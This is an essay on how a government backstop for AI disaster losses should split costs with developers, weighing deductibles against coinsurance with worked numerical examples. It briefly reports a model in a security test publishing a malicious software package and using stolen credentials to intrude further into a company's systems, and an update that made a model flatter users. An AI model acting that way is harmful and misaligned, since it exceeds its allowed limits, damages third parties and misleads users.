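# Coinsurance above the deductible: developers' incentives in very large AI losses

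## How a public backstop would divide the losses from an AI disaster

A public backstop is a government's promise to pay the losses from a certain kind of disaster once they pass a set level. The United States has one for terrorist attacks and another for nuclear accidents. Since 2024, lawyers, insurers and policy researchers have proposed one for disasters that the most capable AI systems might cause, such as a cyberattack that takes down a power grid or a defect in one popular model that harms thousands of businesses on the same day.

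A government that offers a backstop has to decide what share of the losses to leave with the developer, the company that built the system (such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind). It can make the developer pay a first slice in full, a percentage of everything above that slice, or both. This choice divides the cost between the company and taxpayers. It also affects how much the company would save by preventing a disaster or keeping one small, and most of the argument is about this second effect.

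### What private insurers will cover

AI developers can currently buy cover for only a tiny fraction of the losses an AI disaster could cause. In *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, cites press reports that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. Specialist insurers sell businesses that use AI at most $25 million to $50 million each. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, puts the worldwide cost of the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack at roughly $10 billion and the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States at roughly $16 trillion. OpenAI's reported cover would have paid for about 3% of the NotPetya losses.

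Anthropic has already had a loss that its insurance did not fully cover, a $1.5 billion copyright settlement (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). When it filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it told investors that its policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). It added that the insurance industry as a whole might lack the capacity or expertise, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Companies have legal reasons to list every conceivable risk in these filings, so we can infer little from the warning about how likely a catastrophe is. But the warning about capacity is consistent with what insurance brokers report.

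To set a price, an insurer needs to estimate frequency (how likely a harmful event is) and severity (how large the loss is if it happens). AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* points to two obstacles to insuring AI disasters. Insurers lack a record of past damages, and losses could exceed any single insurer's capital. CSIS lists some losses from AI systems that produced false content or infringed copyright, ranging from 812 Canadian dollars, over an airline chatbot's invented refund policy, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. These cases don't help much in estimating severity, because nobody has yet seen AI cause the kind of loss insurers fear most, a tail loss, which is rare and far larger than ordinary losses.

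AI losses may also all arrive together. Fire insurance works because a thousand houses seldom burn on the same night, so premiums from many owners can cover the losses of a few. But three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of AI deployments, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, July 2026), a blueprint for an AI insurance market by 37 authors from insurers, AI companies and universities. A fault in one of those models could bring claims from thousands of customers at once, so insuring many customers would do little to protect an insurer from that loss.

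Insurers have responded by excluding AI losses from ordinary business policies. CSIS counts more than 60 insurers that filed for such exclusions in 2026, and cites reporting that state regulators had approved over 80% of the requests. Hinton (2026), in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*, describes a study by the research organisation RAND which found that most of the market neither explicitly covers AI losses nor excludes them, a position the trade calls silent cover. These policies may pay for some AI losses, but customers would learn how much only after a loss, and perhaps only in court.

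Some experts expect the gap to close. CSIS quotes two insurance law scholars, Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, who expect worries about insurability to prove exaggerated because a specialised market will develop, as it did for cyberattacks. Trout and colleagues, whose lead author works for a startup that sells AI insurance, think policies with limits in the billions are achievable by 2030 if insurers pool their data and agree on standards. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes a mutual, an insurer that the leading AI companies would own jointly, and Trout made a similar case in January. But even Trout and colleagues expect private markets to struggle to cover catastrophes in the low tens of billions of dollars, and they describe larger ones as all but uninsurable without government.

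### Why governments would probably pay anyway

If a disaster exhausted the available insurance and the developer could not pay the rest, victims would still need help. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, argues that governments cannot credibly commit to refusing relief to the victims of a major disaster or to letting a critical industry fail. On this view, taxpayers already backstop AI developers, even if no law requires it.

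The usual example is the aftermath of the September 11 attacks in 2001. Insurers lost $32.5 billion, and many then restricted terrorism cover or stopped selling it. Bank loans often required that cover, so large construction projects and commercial flights came to a halt. The US government then provided subsidised insurance and reinsurance (insurance for insurers). Trout thinks an AI catastrophe could cause the same sequence of events.

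If a rescue would happen anyway, a written backstop mostly changes its terms. A government that commits before a disaster can ask for something in return, and Trout and colleagues suggest security requirements, transparency rules and contributions to the cost. After the disaster, the government has much less to bargain with. But a written promise also makes a probable rescue certain, which may make developers less careful.

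Economists use the term "moral hazard" for taking less care because someone else will pay. This can happen without a contract, and Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, uses "charity hazard" for the version in which a company only expects a bailout. A fair test therefore compares a backstop with the unwritten rescue that people already expect. Depending on how it is drafted, the backstop could leave developers with more or less at stake than they have now.

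None of this applies to an existential catastrophe, which would end or permanently cripple humanity. Trout concedes that governments could not pay for one any more than companies could.

### Who pays what

The standard insurance terms for splitting a loss also apply to a public backstop. The deductible, D, is the first part of a loss, which the developer pays in full. Insurers also call it the retention. The coinsurance share, c, is the percentage of losses above the deductible that the developer pays.

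For example, a developer might face a $20 billion loss with a $5 billion deductible and a 10% share of losses above it. The developer would pay the first $5 billion plus $1.5 billion of the remaining $15 billion, for a total of $6.5 billion. The government would pay the other $13.5 billion. With the deductible alone, the developer would pay $5 billion and the government $15 billion.

Written generally, the retained loss R(L), the total the developer pays when the loss is L, is

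R(L) = L, if L is no larger than D

R(L) = D + c(L − D), if L is larger than D.

The marginal share, r(L), is the fraction of one more dollar of loss that the developer pays when the loss is already L. In the example, the developer pays all of each additional dollar until losses reach $5 billion, and ten cents of each dollar after that. Without the 10% share, the developer would pay nothing toward losses above $5 billion.

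A government may also cap the amount the developer pays above its deductible at K. The second line of the formula then becomes D plus the smaller of c(L − D) and K. If K were $1 billion in the example, the developer would pay at most $6 billion.

These sums assume that the developer can pay. A company is judgment-proof when it is too poor to pay the damages it may owe, and the part it cannot pay does not deter it. If a developer worth $5 billion causes the same $20 billion loss with no insurance and no backstop, it pays $5 billion and goes bankrupt, and the victims bear the other $15 billion. The developer pays the same amount as it would under a backstop with a $5 billion deductible and no share of losses above it. In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) likewise writes that solvency "functions as a kind of deductible", and he treats being judgment-proof and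 moral hazard as the same problem.

The calculations also depend on a court holding the developer liable, which is far from certain. CSIS notes that OpenAI's standard contract limits what a business customer can recover to the fees the customer paid over the previous twelve months. Friedman warns that his scheme would have little effect if courts rarely find AI companies liable, and the same is true of a deductible or a share of losses above it.

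### What the AI proposals say about the split

Trout and Friedman, who wrote two of the main proposals, are chiefly interested in developers' incentives. The other proposals stack layers of private and public money, as existing American schemes do. Stetler (2025), in *Reinsuring AI*, draws on programmes for nuclear power, terrorism, crops and floods to design three tiers. The blueprint and CSIS take the nuclear scheme as their main model.

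| Proposal | Who pays first | Who pays the excess | Developer's percentage of the excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trout | No deductible set | Government | None; a fee in advance |
| Stetler | Compulsory private insurance, with an industry pool for recurring smaller losses | Federal government, as reinsurer | None stated in the abstract |
| Friedman | The firm at fault, by default until its money runs out | Rival AI firms | None; repayable loans as an option |
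| Trout and colleagues | Private insurers, then the industry | Government | None in the catastrophe chapter |
| CSIS | Private retention, then an industry pool | Federal government | None |

That last column includes no percentage share above the deductible. This is a little surprising, because Trout himself lists both deductibles and copayments among insurers' ordinary remedies for moral hazard, and a copayment, like a percentage share, leaves the customer with part of each loss.

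Trout's proposal also addresses incentives by making the scheme compulsory for any developer that trains a model above a certain amount of computing power, and by charging a fee that rises with the risk. He prefers a direct indemnity (a promise to pay the developer's liabilities) to reinsurance because it would let the government influence the developer directly rather than through an insurer. Stetler's top tier is reinsurance, so the government's promise would be to the insurers. They would bear any deductible or share of losses written into it unless their own contracts passed it on to developers.

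Friedman's scheme would use no public money. If one AI company caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all of it, the law would make its rivals cover the remainder, in proportion to how risky each was. He expects this to give them a reason to watch one another. Making the rivals pay only after the company at fault goes bankrupt would keep moral hazard lowest, but he doubts that this is always wise, because the company might be close to an important safety discovery, or less scrupulous competitors might buy its assets. So he also considers having the rivals start paying earlier, for example once losses reach a fixed sum or a percentage of what the company could pay. That percentage would set the size of the deductible, not a share of the losses above it.

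Friedman also suggests an arrangement closer to coinsurance, in which the rivals' money might take the form of conditional loans that the company at fault would repay over time. If it repaid them in full, the company would eventually bear the entire loss above the deductible. But a company that had just caused a catastrophe might never earn enough to repay. Friedman offers the loans as one possible design tool and does not work out the terms.

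The industry layer in the blueprint and in the CSIS plan is another partial exception. A developer whose system caused a disaster would presumably contribute to that layer as a member of the industry, and so would pay something beyond its own retention, though neither document specifies how much. The developer would owe nothing for losses above that layer.

The sizes of the layers are unsettled. According to CSIS, the blueprint sketches a scheme for AI with roughly $500 million in private retention and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. But in their catastrophe chapter, Trout and colleagues give $500 million and $13 billion as the layers of the nuclear scheme, and they label the proportions in their AI diagram as illustrative. Neither set of numbers is a worked-out recommendation. CSIS cares more about the order, in which industry pays before the federal government so that developers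 "retain a financial stake" in prevention. It also wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal standards agency, to build a database of AI incidents before Congress settles the details of a backstop.

### Where governments stood in December 2026

No government appears to have adopted a backstop for AI catastrophes by early December 2026. The US debate that autumn was about liability. In October, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reported that the Trump administration had embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety, but that who would pay was still unsettled. A month later, officials on the president's AI task force recommended easing liability to encourage companies to disclose problems (Eastland, 2026, *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*). The existing terrorism programme can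 apply to a cyberattack only if the government certifies it as an act of terrorism, so it would not cover an accident.

China has gone furthest in putting the state behind AI insurance. In March 2026 four government agencies called for a national system of risk reserves to support specialised insurance in AI and other priority technologies, with pilots in three regions. The plan is meant to speed up adoption, and CSIS's account of it includes no commitment by Beijing to pay a developer's losses above a set level.

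## What a deductible rewards and what it leaves unrewarded

The argument for charging developers a percentage above the deductible starts from the claim that a developer can affect how large a disaster becomes, as well as whether one happens. With only a deductible, D, the developer pays for all losses up to D and nothing above it. So if losses are going to pass D anyway, the backstop gives the developer no financial reason to pay for precautions that would only reduce the losses above D.

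The step about the marginal share follows from the definition of a deductible, but whether developers can limit a disaster is a question of fact. A deductible does give developers some reason to be careful, though the conclusion is easily shortened into the claim that it gives them none.

### Precautions that limit the damage

Insurance economists distinguish between making an accident less likely and making it less costly. Parra and Winter (2023) give household examples in *Optimal Insurance Contracts under Moral Hazard*, a survey of the theory. A burglar alarm lowers the chance of a theft, while fire sprinklers reduce the damage from a fire without changing the chance that one starts. Some precautions, such as driving more slowly, do both.

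AI developers have several equivalents of the sprinkler. One is staged release, in which a company gives a few users a new model before releasing it widely. When Anthropic introduced two models in June 2026, it opened Claude Fable 5 to everyone but let only selected partners use Claude Mythos 5, according to The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). If Mythos 5 had contained a dangerous fault, fewer people could have triggered or exploited it.

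A developer that runs a model on its own servers can also switch it off. Anthropic did so within days of that release, after the US government ordered it to stop foreign nationals from using either model. It disabled both for all customers on June 12, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*. Fable 5 returned on July 1, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). The order concerned export controls rather than an accident, but a company could also switch off a model in an emergency. Doing so would be expensive, since Anthropic went almost three weeks without a product it had just launched.

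Recalling a faulty version can take longer. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. OpenAI released the update on April 25, 2025 and began withdrawing it on April 28. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* reports that the next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the withdrawal was complete for free users but not yet for paying ones. OpenAI had 500 million active users at the time, so a delay of a few days could expose many people to a fault.

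A company cannot stop something it hasn't noticed, so shutdowns and recalls depend on monitoring. An incident that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 shows how much a quick response can matter. During a security test, Anthropic told Mythos 5 that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the model connected. The model wrote a malicious software package and published it on PyPI, a public registry from which programmers download code. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the package stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company. The model obtained that company's credentials and used them to get further into the company's systems.

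PyPI's automatic defences then removed the package, which very probably limited the number of affected systems, though we can't say by how much. Some of the early downloads came from automated scanners, so downloads might not have continued at 15 an hour.

Anthropic had no part in the quick response. It found the incident only when it reviewed 141,006 test runs in late July, and the earliest of the three break-ins it discovered dated from April. It acknowledged that monitoring the test logs in real time would have helped it find the problem sooner. The case is therefore good evidence that a quick response limits harm and that the developer could have been faster, but weaker evidence that developers will act quickly without a reason to.

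Some developers have fewer of these options. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, cannot switch off or recall the copies that other people run. It can limit the damage only through decisions it makes before release.

### How much a precaution is worth to the developer

What a developer gains from a precaution depends on who pays each dollar of the loss. Assa (2014), in *On Optimal Reinsurance Policy with Distortion Risk Measures and Premiums*, calls the insurer's share of each additional dollar the "marginal indemnification function". The developer's marginal share, r(l), is the remainder. Adding up r(l) for every dollar from zero to L gives the developer's retained loss, R(L).

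Let S(l) be the chance that the loss in a given year exceeds l. The developer pays its share of the dollar at level l only if the loss gets that far, so on average that dollar costs it r(l) × S(l). Adding up all the dollars gives

Expected retained loss = ∫ r(l) S(l) dl,

where l runs from zero to the largest possible loss.

A precaution lowers S(l) at some levels of loss, or at all of them. If the chance is S₀(l) without the precaution and S₁(l) with it, then

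Value to the developer = ∫ r(l) [S₀(l) − S₁(l)] dl.

The value to society is the same sum with r(l) equal to 1 throughout, because someone bears every dollar of the loss, whether the developer, the government or a victim. With only a deductible, the developer's sum stops at D, so it excludes any effect a precaution has on the chance of losses above D.

### Two precautions compared

Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing a serious incident. If one happens, it costs $2 billion with probability 0.6, $20 billion with probability 0.3 and $200 billion with probability 0.1. The deductible is $5 billion, and the government pays everything above it.

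Precaution A, such as more thorough testing before release, halves the chance of an incident. Precaution B, such as a shutdown system that works in hours instead of days, doesn't change that chance but reduces the $200 billion loss to $20 billion. The table divides the loss into slices and shows the average yearly cost of each slice and how much each precaution saves.

| Slice of the loss | Yearly chance that losses fill it | Expected cost a year | Developer's marginal share | Saved by A | Saved by B |
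|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 to $2 billion | 1% | $20 million | 1 | $10 million | $0 |
| $2 billion to $5 billion | 0.4% | $12 million | 1 | $6 million | $0 |
| $5 billion to $20 billion | 0.4% | $60 million | 0 | $30 million | $0 |
| $20 billion to $200 billion | 0.1% | $180 million | 0 | $90 million | $180 million |
| Total | | $272 million | | $136 million | $180 million |
| Developer's part | | $32 million | | $16 million | $0 |

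Precaution A is worth $136 million a year to society and $16 million to the developer. Precaution B is worth $180 million a year to society and nothing to the developer, which pays $5 billion whether the incident costs $20 billion or $200 billion. If each precaution cost $10 million a year, a developer that considered only its own payments would buy A and turn down B, even though B is worth more to society.

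These figures are invented, and the ranking of the two precautions depends on them. B ranks higher because two thirds of the expected loss lies in the top slice, which an incident reaches only once in a thousand years on average. Nobody knows whether real AI losses are distributed this way, but the top slice may be growing. Trout and colleagues judge that the upper bound of incident severity is rising because AI agents have gained abilities faster than they have become reliable. They cite the change from invented refund policies in 2022 to wrongful death cases in 2025.

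The example may also understate B's value, because it counts only the direct loss, and very large losses can do further damage to the economy. Trout and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, a catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damage could erase several trillion dollars of economic output if it set off a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew cover.

However, the zero in the last column counts only what the developer would pay toward the loss. A developer might also lose customers, staff and investors, and more of them after a $200 billion disaster than after a $20 billion one. I put little weight on this, because such penalties tend to level off as losses grow. Zeckhauser (1995), in *Insurance and Catastrophes*, observed that a company can fire a manager only once, so losing $200 million may be little worse for the manager than losing $100 million. Similarly, the first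 $20 billion of losses may do most of the damage to a company's reputation.

### What a deductible does reward

A deductible rewards Precaution A because the developer pays nothing for an incident that never happens, but the reward is at most D for each incident prevented. In the example, preventing an average incident saves the developer $3.2 billion and society $27.2 billion, so the developer's incentive to prevent incidents is about an eighth as strong as it should be.

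If the government raised the deductible to $20 billion, precaution A would be worth $46 million a year to the developer instead of $16 million. But precaution B would still be worth nothing, because the developer would pay $20 billion with or without it. The deductible alone would reward B only if the government set it above $20 billion, which few developers could pay. The government could instead reward B by charging the developer a percentage of the losses above the deductible.

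A deductible also rewards making a disaster smaller if the loss ends up below D. Suppose another precaution reduced the $20 billion incident to $2 billion. The developer would then pay $2 billion instead of $5 billion if the incident happened, saving it $9 million a year on average, while society would save $54 million a year. A developer with only a deductible gains nothing from the part of the reduction that lies above the deductible.

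This matters most at the start of an incident, when nobody knows how large it will be. Health economists have studied the same problem in patients. In *Shifted deductibles for high risks* (van Kleef, 2009), the price a patient effectively pays for treatment depends on the chance of exceeding the deductible. A patient who is sure to exceed it has little reason to economise in January, since one more treatment will not change what the patient pays for the year.

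An AI developer that has just discovered an incident is in a similar position. In the example, the loss has a 60% chance of staying under the deductible, so reducing it by one dollar, whatever its final size, would save the developer 60 cents on average. Once losses have passed $5 billion, the same reduction would save it nothing. Its financial incentive to respond is therefore strongest early, when a quick response may also do the most good, and disappears once a very large disaster is clearly under way.

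### When a deductible is enough

The economist Bengt Holmström proved in 1979 that the best contract is a deductible alone, where the customer pays no share of the loss above it, when the customer's care affects only the probability of an accident and not the size of the loss. Parra and Winter explain the result using a customer who dislikes risk and an insurer who cannot observe the customer's care.

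To limit moral hazard, the contract has to leave part of the loss with the customer. But bearing risk makes a risk-averse customer worse off, so the best contract exposes the customer to as little risk as possible while still producing the right amount of care.

If care affects only the probability of an accident, the insurer learns nothing about the customer's care from the size of the loss. A careless customer is more likely to have an accident, but faces the same range of losses in an accident as a careful one. Charging more after a large loss than after a small one would therefore add risk for the customer without encouraging more care. Ideally, the customer would pay the same fixed amount after every accident, but no one would report an accident that cost less than that amount. So the customer pays small losses in full and the fixed amount for anything larger, which is a deductible.

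The example leads to the same conclusion. Precaution A halves the chance of an incident without changing the mix of small and large ones, so its value to the developer depends only on the average amount the developer pays per incident, which is $3.2 billion under the deductible. A developer that had no deductible and paid about 11.8% of every loss would pay the same average, and A would again be worth $16 million a year to it. But it would owe about $24 billion after the largest incident, compared with $5 billion under the deductible. If A were the only kind of precaution available, the deductible would give the developer the same incentive with much less risk.

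The best contract is nearly the opposite when care affects only the size of the loss. Parra and Winter use the example of an earthquake. A homeowner can't make an earthquake less likely but can brace the house against one. Making the owner pay just because an earthquake happened would punish bad luck. But a very large loss is more likely if the owner did not brace the house, so the owner's payment should grow with the loss. This assumes that a larger loss is stronger evidence of carelessness, which is usually but not always true. Under the best contract, the insurer therefore pays small losses in full and only part of each loss above a critical value.

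Parra and Winter add that insurers do not sell contracts like this. They conclude, more modestly, that deductibles are an inefficient way to deal with customers who can limit the size of a loss. Holmström found that the best contract for customers who can affect both the probability and the size of a loss may combine a deductible with coinsurance above it. AI developers appear to be such customers, but his result does not establish how large their share of losses above the deductible should be, or whether it should rise with the loss.

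These models need care when applied to a public backstop, because they solve for the contract that is best for a risk-averse customer in a competitive insurance market. A government has other aims, such as making sure that victims get paid. A large company's shareholders can spread their money across many companies, so they may mind the risk much less than a homeowner would. If a developer did not mind risk at all and could pay any loss, leaving it with the whole loss would give it the right incentives with no downside. For a developer that does not mind risk, the case for limiting its payment to a deductible would therefore have to rest on something else, such as its limited wealth.

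Other parts of insurance theory also favour contracts without percentage sharing, but for reasons that have little to do with care. Assa finds that in the best reinsurance contracts, the reinsurer pays either all of an additional dollar of loss or none of it. Assa's model takes the chances of different losses as given, so nobody in it can reduce them. The model also requires that neither side's payment falls as the total loss grows. Assa writes that this rules out moral hazard because both sides feel any increase, but a deductible meets the requirement, and a customer who has used up a deductible feels no further increase.

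### Trading frequent losses for larger ones

A deductible can leave a useful precaution unrewarded, and Zeckhauser describes how it could also reward a harmful one. He uses the term "distribution distortion" for cases in which an insured person or company accepts larger losses in return for a lower chance of a loss. A customer that pays the same amount for every loss above the deductible will want as few of those losses as possible, however large each one is.

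One of his examples is a manufacturer with slight evidence that its product is dangerous. If it withdraws the product, it takes a certain but limited loss. If it does nothing, it will probably lose nothing, but it might face a catastrophe. An AI developer with an ambiguous warning about a new model would have much the same choice.

Zeckhauser gives the example of a company that owns a contaminated waste site. Cleaning it up would cost 100. Leaving it alone carries a 20% chance of a leak that would cost 1,000, or 200 on average, so an uninsured company that didn't mind risk would clean up. If the company has insurance with a deductible of 200 and pays 10% of anything above that, a leak would cost it 280, or 56 on average. The insurance is unlikely to pay for a clean-up before anything has leaked, so the company would save money on average by leaving the site alone.

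This policy already includes a 10% share of losses above the deductible, but that share would have had to exceed 37.5% to change the company's decision.

In a second example, the customer chooses between two patterns of loss. In one, the loss is equally likely to be any amount between 0 and 2, with an average of 1. In the other, there is no loss a quarter of the time, and otherwise the loss falls between 1 and 2, which gives a higher average of 1.125. Zeckhauser compares six arrangements, including no insurance at all and a fixed percentage of every loss. The customer picks the worse pattern only under the deductible, because that pattern offers a one in four chance of paying nothing and the insurer bears most of the cost of the larger losses.

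Suppose the AI developer in the example made a change that lowered the yearly chance of an incident from 1% to 0.9% but turned every $20 billion incident into a $200 billion one. It might, for instance, move all its customers from several separate systems to a single one with better defences, which would make break-ins rarer but let each one affect every customer. The developer's expected payments would fall from $32 million a year to about $29 million, while society's expected loss would rise from $272 million to about $731 million. A developer with only a deductible would gain from this change even if keeping the separate systems cost nothing.

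A very small share would solve distribution distortion if that were the only problem. Zeckhauser suggests charging the customer a constant fraction of every loss, such as 0.1%. The customer would then prefer whichever option had the lowest average loss, just as the insurer would. But such a small share would give the customer little reason to spend money or effort on prevention. The insurer usually doesn't pay for precautions, so the customer would bear their full cost and get a thousandth of the benefit.

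Zeckhauser's examples are hypothetical, and he doesn't measure how often insured companies behave this way. He does mention real cases that fit the pattern, including that of Nick Leeson, a trader at the British bank Barings. After losing a great deal of the bank's money, Leeson gambled more of it in the hope that the Japanese market would move in his favor. Like a company that has used up its deductible, he had little more to lose, though he was protecting himself rather than responding to an insurance policy.

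### Do AI developers control only how often disasters happen?

The case for a share above the deductible would be much weaker if developers could prevent disasters but not limit them. This may be true of some disasters. A cyberattack could spread across the world before the developer noticed it, and shutting down the developer's servers would not stop a stolen copy of the model. Some of the most visible precautions are also attempts at prevention. In September 2026, OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models and then delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over its researchers' safety concerns (Ortutay, 2026, *A timeline of developments in AI safety*). If developers could only prevent disasters, Holmström's result would apply, and a deductible would be enough.

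But much of what determines the size of a disaster happens before it starts. A developer decides how many customers get a model at once, which outside systems the model can reach, and whether anyone has rehearsed a shutdown. As with sprinklers, the company has to pay for these precautions in advance, and they still work when events move too fast for anyone to make a good decision. In their blueprint, Trout and colleagues treat containment as separate from the evaluations and monitoring meant to catch problems earlier. They recommend that insurers approve a panel of specialist technical responders before an incident, so that policyholders know whom to call.

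Even a developer that could only prevent incidents would have to choose which ones to prevent. Holmström's result assumes that care makes all accidents less likely in the same proportion, as precaution A does, but safety work is often more specific. A company might spend its next million dollars on reducing common errors in its customer service agents, or on making it harder for anyone to use its model to attack a power grid.

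With only a deductible, the developer has a reason to choose the programme that is worth less to society. In the example, halving the chance of a $2 billion incident would save the developer $6 million a year. Eliminating the $200 billion incidents would save it $5 million a year, because it would pay only the first $5 billion of each. If the two programmes cost the same and the developer could afford only one, it would do better to work on the smaller incidents, even though society would gain only $6 million a year from that work, compared with $200 million from eliminating the larger ones.

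## What a share above the deductible adds, and how large it should be

Suppose the government in the example keeps the $5 billion deductible but also makes the developer pay 10% of any loss above it. The developer would then owe $6.5 billion after a $20 billion incident and $24.5 billion after a $200 billion one, instead of $5 billion in both cases. Its expected payments would rise from $32 million a year to $56 million.

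Precaution A, which halves the chance of an incident, would be worth $28 million a year to the developer instead of $16 million. Precaution B, which cuts a $200 billion loss to $20 billion, would be worth $18 million a year instead of nothing. If each cost $10 million a year, the developer would now buy both.

Both precautions are still worth far more to society than to the developer. Society gains $136 million a year from A and $180 million from B, and the developer receives about a fifth of A's benefit and a tenth of B's. If B cost $30 million a year, the developer would turn it down, even though society would gain six times that amount.

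### What a small share can do

When a precaution only reduces losses above the deductible, a developer that bears a share c of those losses gains c times the benefit. So it will pay for the precaution only if the benefit is more than 1/c times the cost. That means more than ten times the cost with a 10% share, four times with a 25% share, and twice with a 50% share. This assumes that the developer can pay its share and doesn't pass it on to an insurer.

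Nobody knows the returns on AI safety spending well enough to use this rule to set the right share. The rule does suggest that a 10% share would lead developers to take the precautions with the highest returns, such as rehearsing a shutdown, but to skip expensive ones that are still well worth having.

When two options cost a developer about the same, a much smaller share is enough to change which one it prefers. With only a deductible, the developer in the example gained by moving all its customers onto one system, which made incidents slightly rarer but far larger. A 0.7% share would remove that gain. With a 10% share, the move would raise the developer's expected payments by $43 million a year.

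The same is true of the choice between two safety programmes. With only a deductible, the developer saved more by halving the chance of a $2 billion incident ($6 million a year) than by eliminating $200 billion incidents ($5 million). A 10% share raises the second figure to $24.5 million and leaves the first unchanged. Any share above about 0.5% would reverse the ranking. A small share can therefore direct an existing safety budget to the right risks, but making the budget as big as it should be takes a large share or some other measure.

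### How a premium can fill the gap

The government could also charge the developer a premium that falls when the developer becomes safer. Let p be the fraction of any change in the government's expected cost that the government passes back through the premium. If the expected loss above the deductible rises by one dollar, the developer pays c directly. The government pays the other 1 − c, and the premium rises by p times that amount. In total, the developer bears

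c + (1 − c)p

of each dollar above the deductible. With c at 10% and p at 50%, this comes to 55%. Precaution B would then be worth $99 million a year to the developer, $18 million of it through the share and $81 million through a lower premium.

The premium's effect on incentives depends on how far it responds to the developer's precautions, not on its size. With the deductible alone, the government's expected cost in the example is $240 million a year. A flat annual fee of $240 million would cover that cost, but p would be zero because the developer would pay the same fee with or without precaution B. It would have no more reason to buy B than if the cover were free.

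The next table shows what precaution B is worth to the developer under different combinations. Its value to society is $180 million a year throughout.

| Developer's share above the deductible | Premium doesn't respond (p = 0) | Half passed back (p = 50%) | Nearly all passed back (p = 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $90 million | $162 million |
| 10% | $18 million | $99 million | $164 million |
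| 30% | $54 million | $117 million | $167 million |

Raising the share from zero to 30% adds about $5 million to B's value if the premium responds to nearly everything, and $54 million if it doesn't respond at all. A share above the deductible therefore matters most for care that the government cannot observe and price.

A government will find some kinds of care much easier to price than others. It can check whether a developer ran a set of tests before release, or whether it keeps a model's weights on secure machines. It will struggle to judge whether engineers take an odd log entry seriously, or whether a manager would really switch off a profitable product at short notice. It also sets the premium before an incident, so a developer cannot lower that premium by responding faster. For the decision about how fast to respond, p is therefore close to zero, and the share provides nearly all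 of the incentive.

Future premiums could make up some of the difference. Parra and Winter describe a model in which a customer takes care today partly because, after an accident, insurers would consider it riskier and charge it more. This works only if insurers are initially unsure how risky each customer is. It is also a weak incentive against disasters that happen once in a thousand years, because insurers can learn almost nothing about the risk of one from ten years without an accident.

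Pricing does seem to change behaviour where insurers can watch it closely. Trout cites an American study of drivers who let their insurers monitor them in return for a possible discount. They were already safer than average, and became 30% safer once monitored. Similarly, an industry body inspects American nuclear plants, and the operators' mutual insurer uses the results when it sets premiums. AI developers are probably harder to monitor because they change their products every few months, whereas an insurer can collect data on a driver's braking every day and nuclear inspectors have decades of experience with a few types of reactor.

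### Trout's risk-priced fee

The compulsory scheme in Trout's 2024 paper is the most detailed plan for pricing AI catastrophe risk, and it would make p as high as possible. For each training run, a developer would pay a fee that depends on the run's effective compute (computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms).

Trout wants to avoid the pricing used in the American nuclear scheme, where the government charged each plant a fee proportional to its maximum power output. An operator could lower that fee only by building a smaller plant, not by running the plant more carefully, so p was zero for almost everything the operator did.

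To set the AI fee, a government agency would estimate how much harm various disasters would do. It would get the probabilities by surveying independent experts and the developers regularly, perhaps once a year. Respondents would typically estimate how likely a certain disaster is, within a certain time, for a model trained with a given amount of compute. The developers probably know the most about their own systems, but they have a reason to understate the risk because they pay the fee.

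Trout proposes using the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method the psychologist Dražen Prelec published in 2004. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts how others will answer. Respondents earn more for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. If the group predicts that 15% will put the chance of a disaster above 1%, and 30% do, those 30% earn a bonus.

This encourages honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who believes the risk is high expects that view to be more common than the rest of the group predicts, and so expects to earn the most by stating it. Honest answers are an equilibrium, meaning nobody gains by lying if they expect enough others to tell the truth and have no other reason to lie.

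Developers have another reason to lie. Trout suggests making the survey payments large enough to outweigh it, or ignoring a developer's own answers when calculating its fee. He would also make sure most respondents were independent experts, fine collusion heavily, reward whistleblowers, and bar participants from polling experts just before the official survey. Developers could report what their private information implied about risk without revealing the information itself.

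Some of the money would pay for safety research. Developers would choose which projects to support, and the government would add to their contributions under a formula that favours projects with many backers. Trout reasons that any one developer will spend too little on research that also helps its rivals.

The plan has several weaknesses, some of which Trout acknowledges. Developers could collude, which would be easier for a handful of large ones than for a crowd. Ignoring a developer's answers when setting its own fee removes its reason to understate the risk, but those answers would still affect its rivals' fees. Trout presents this as a prisoner's dilemma that would keep developers from jointly lowering their estimates, but it could also tempt each of them to exaggerate the risk.

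A harder problem is that the survey rewards answers by comparing them with other answers. Insurers who misprice car accidents find out within a year or two, but experts who are all honestly mistaken about a rare disaster could go on earning bonuses for decades. Trout says the available studies of the method fit the theory, but that the method needs more testing.

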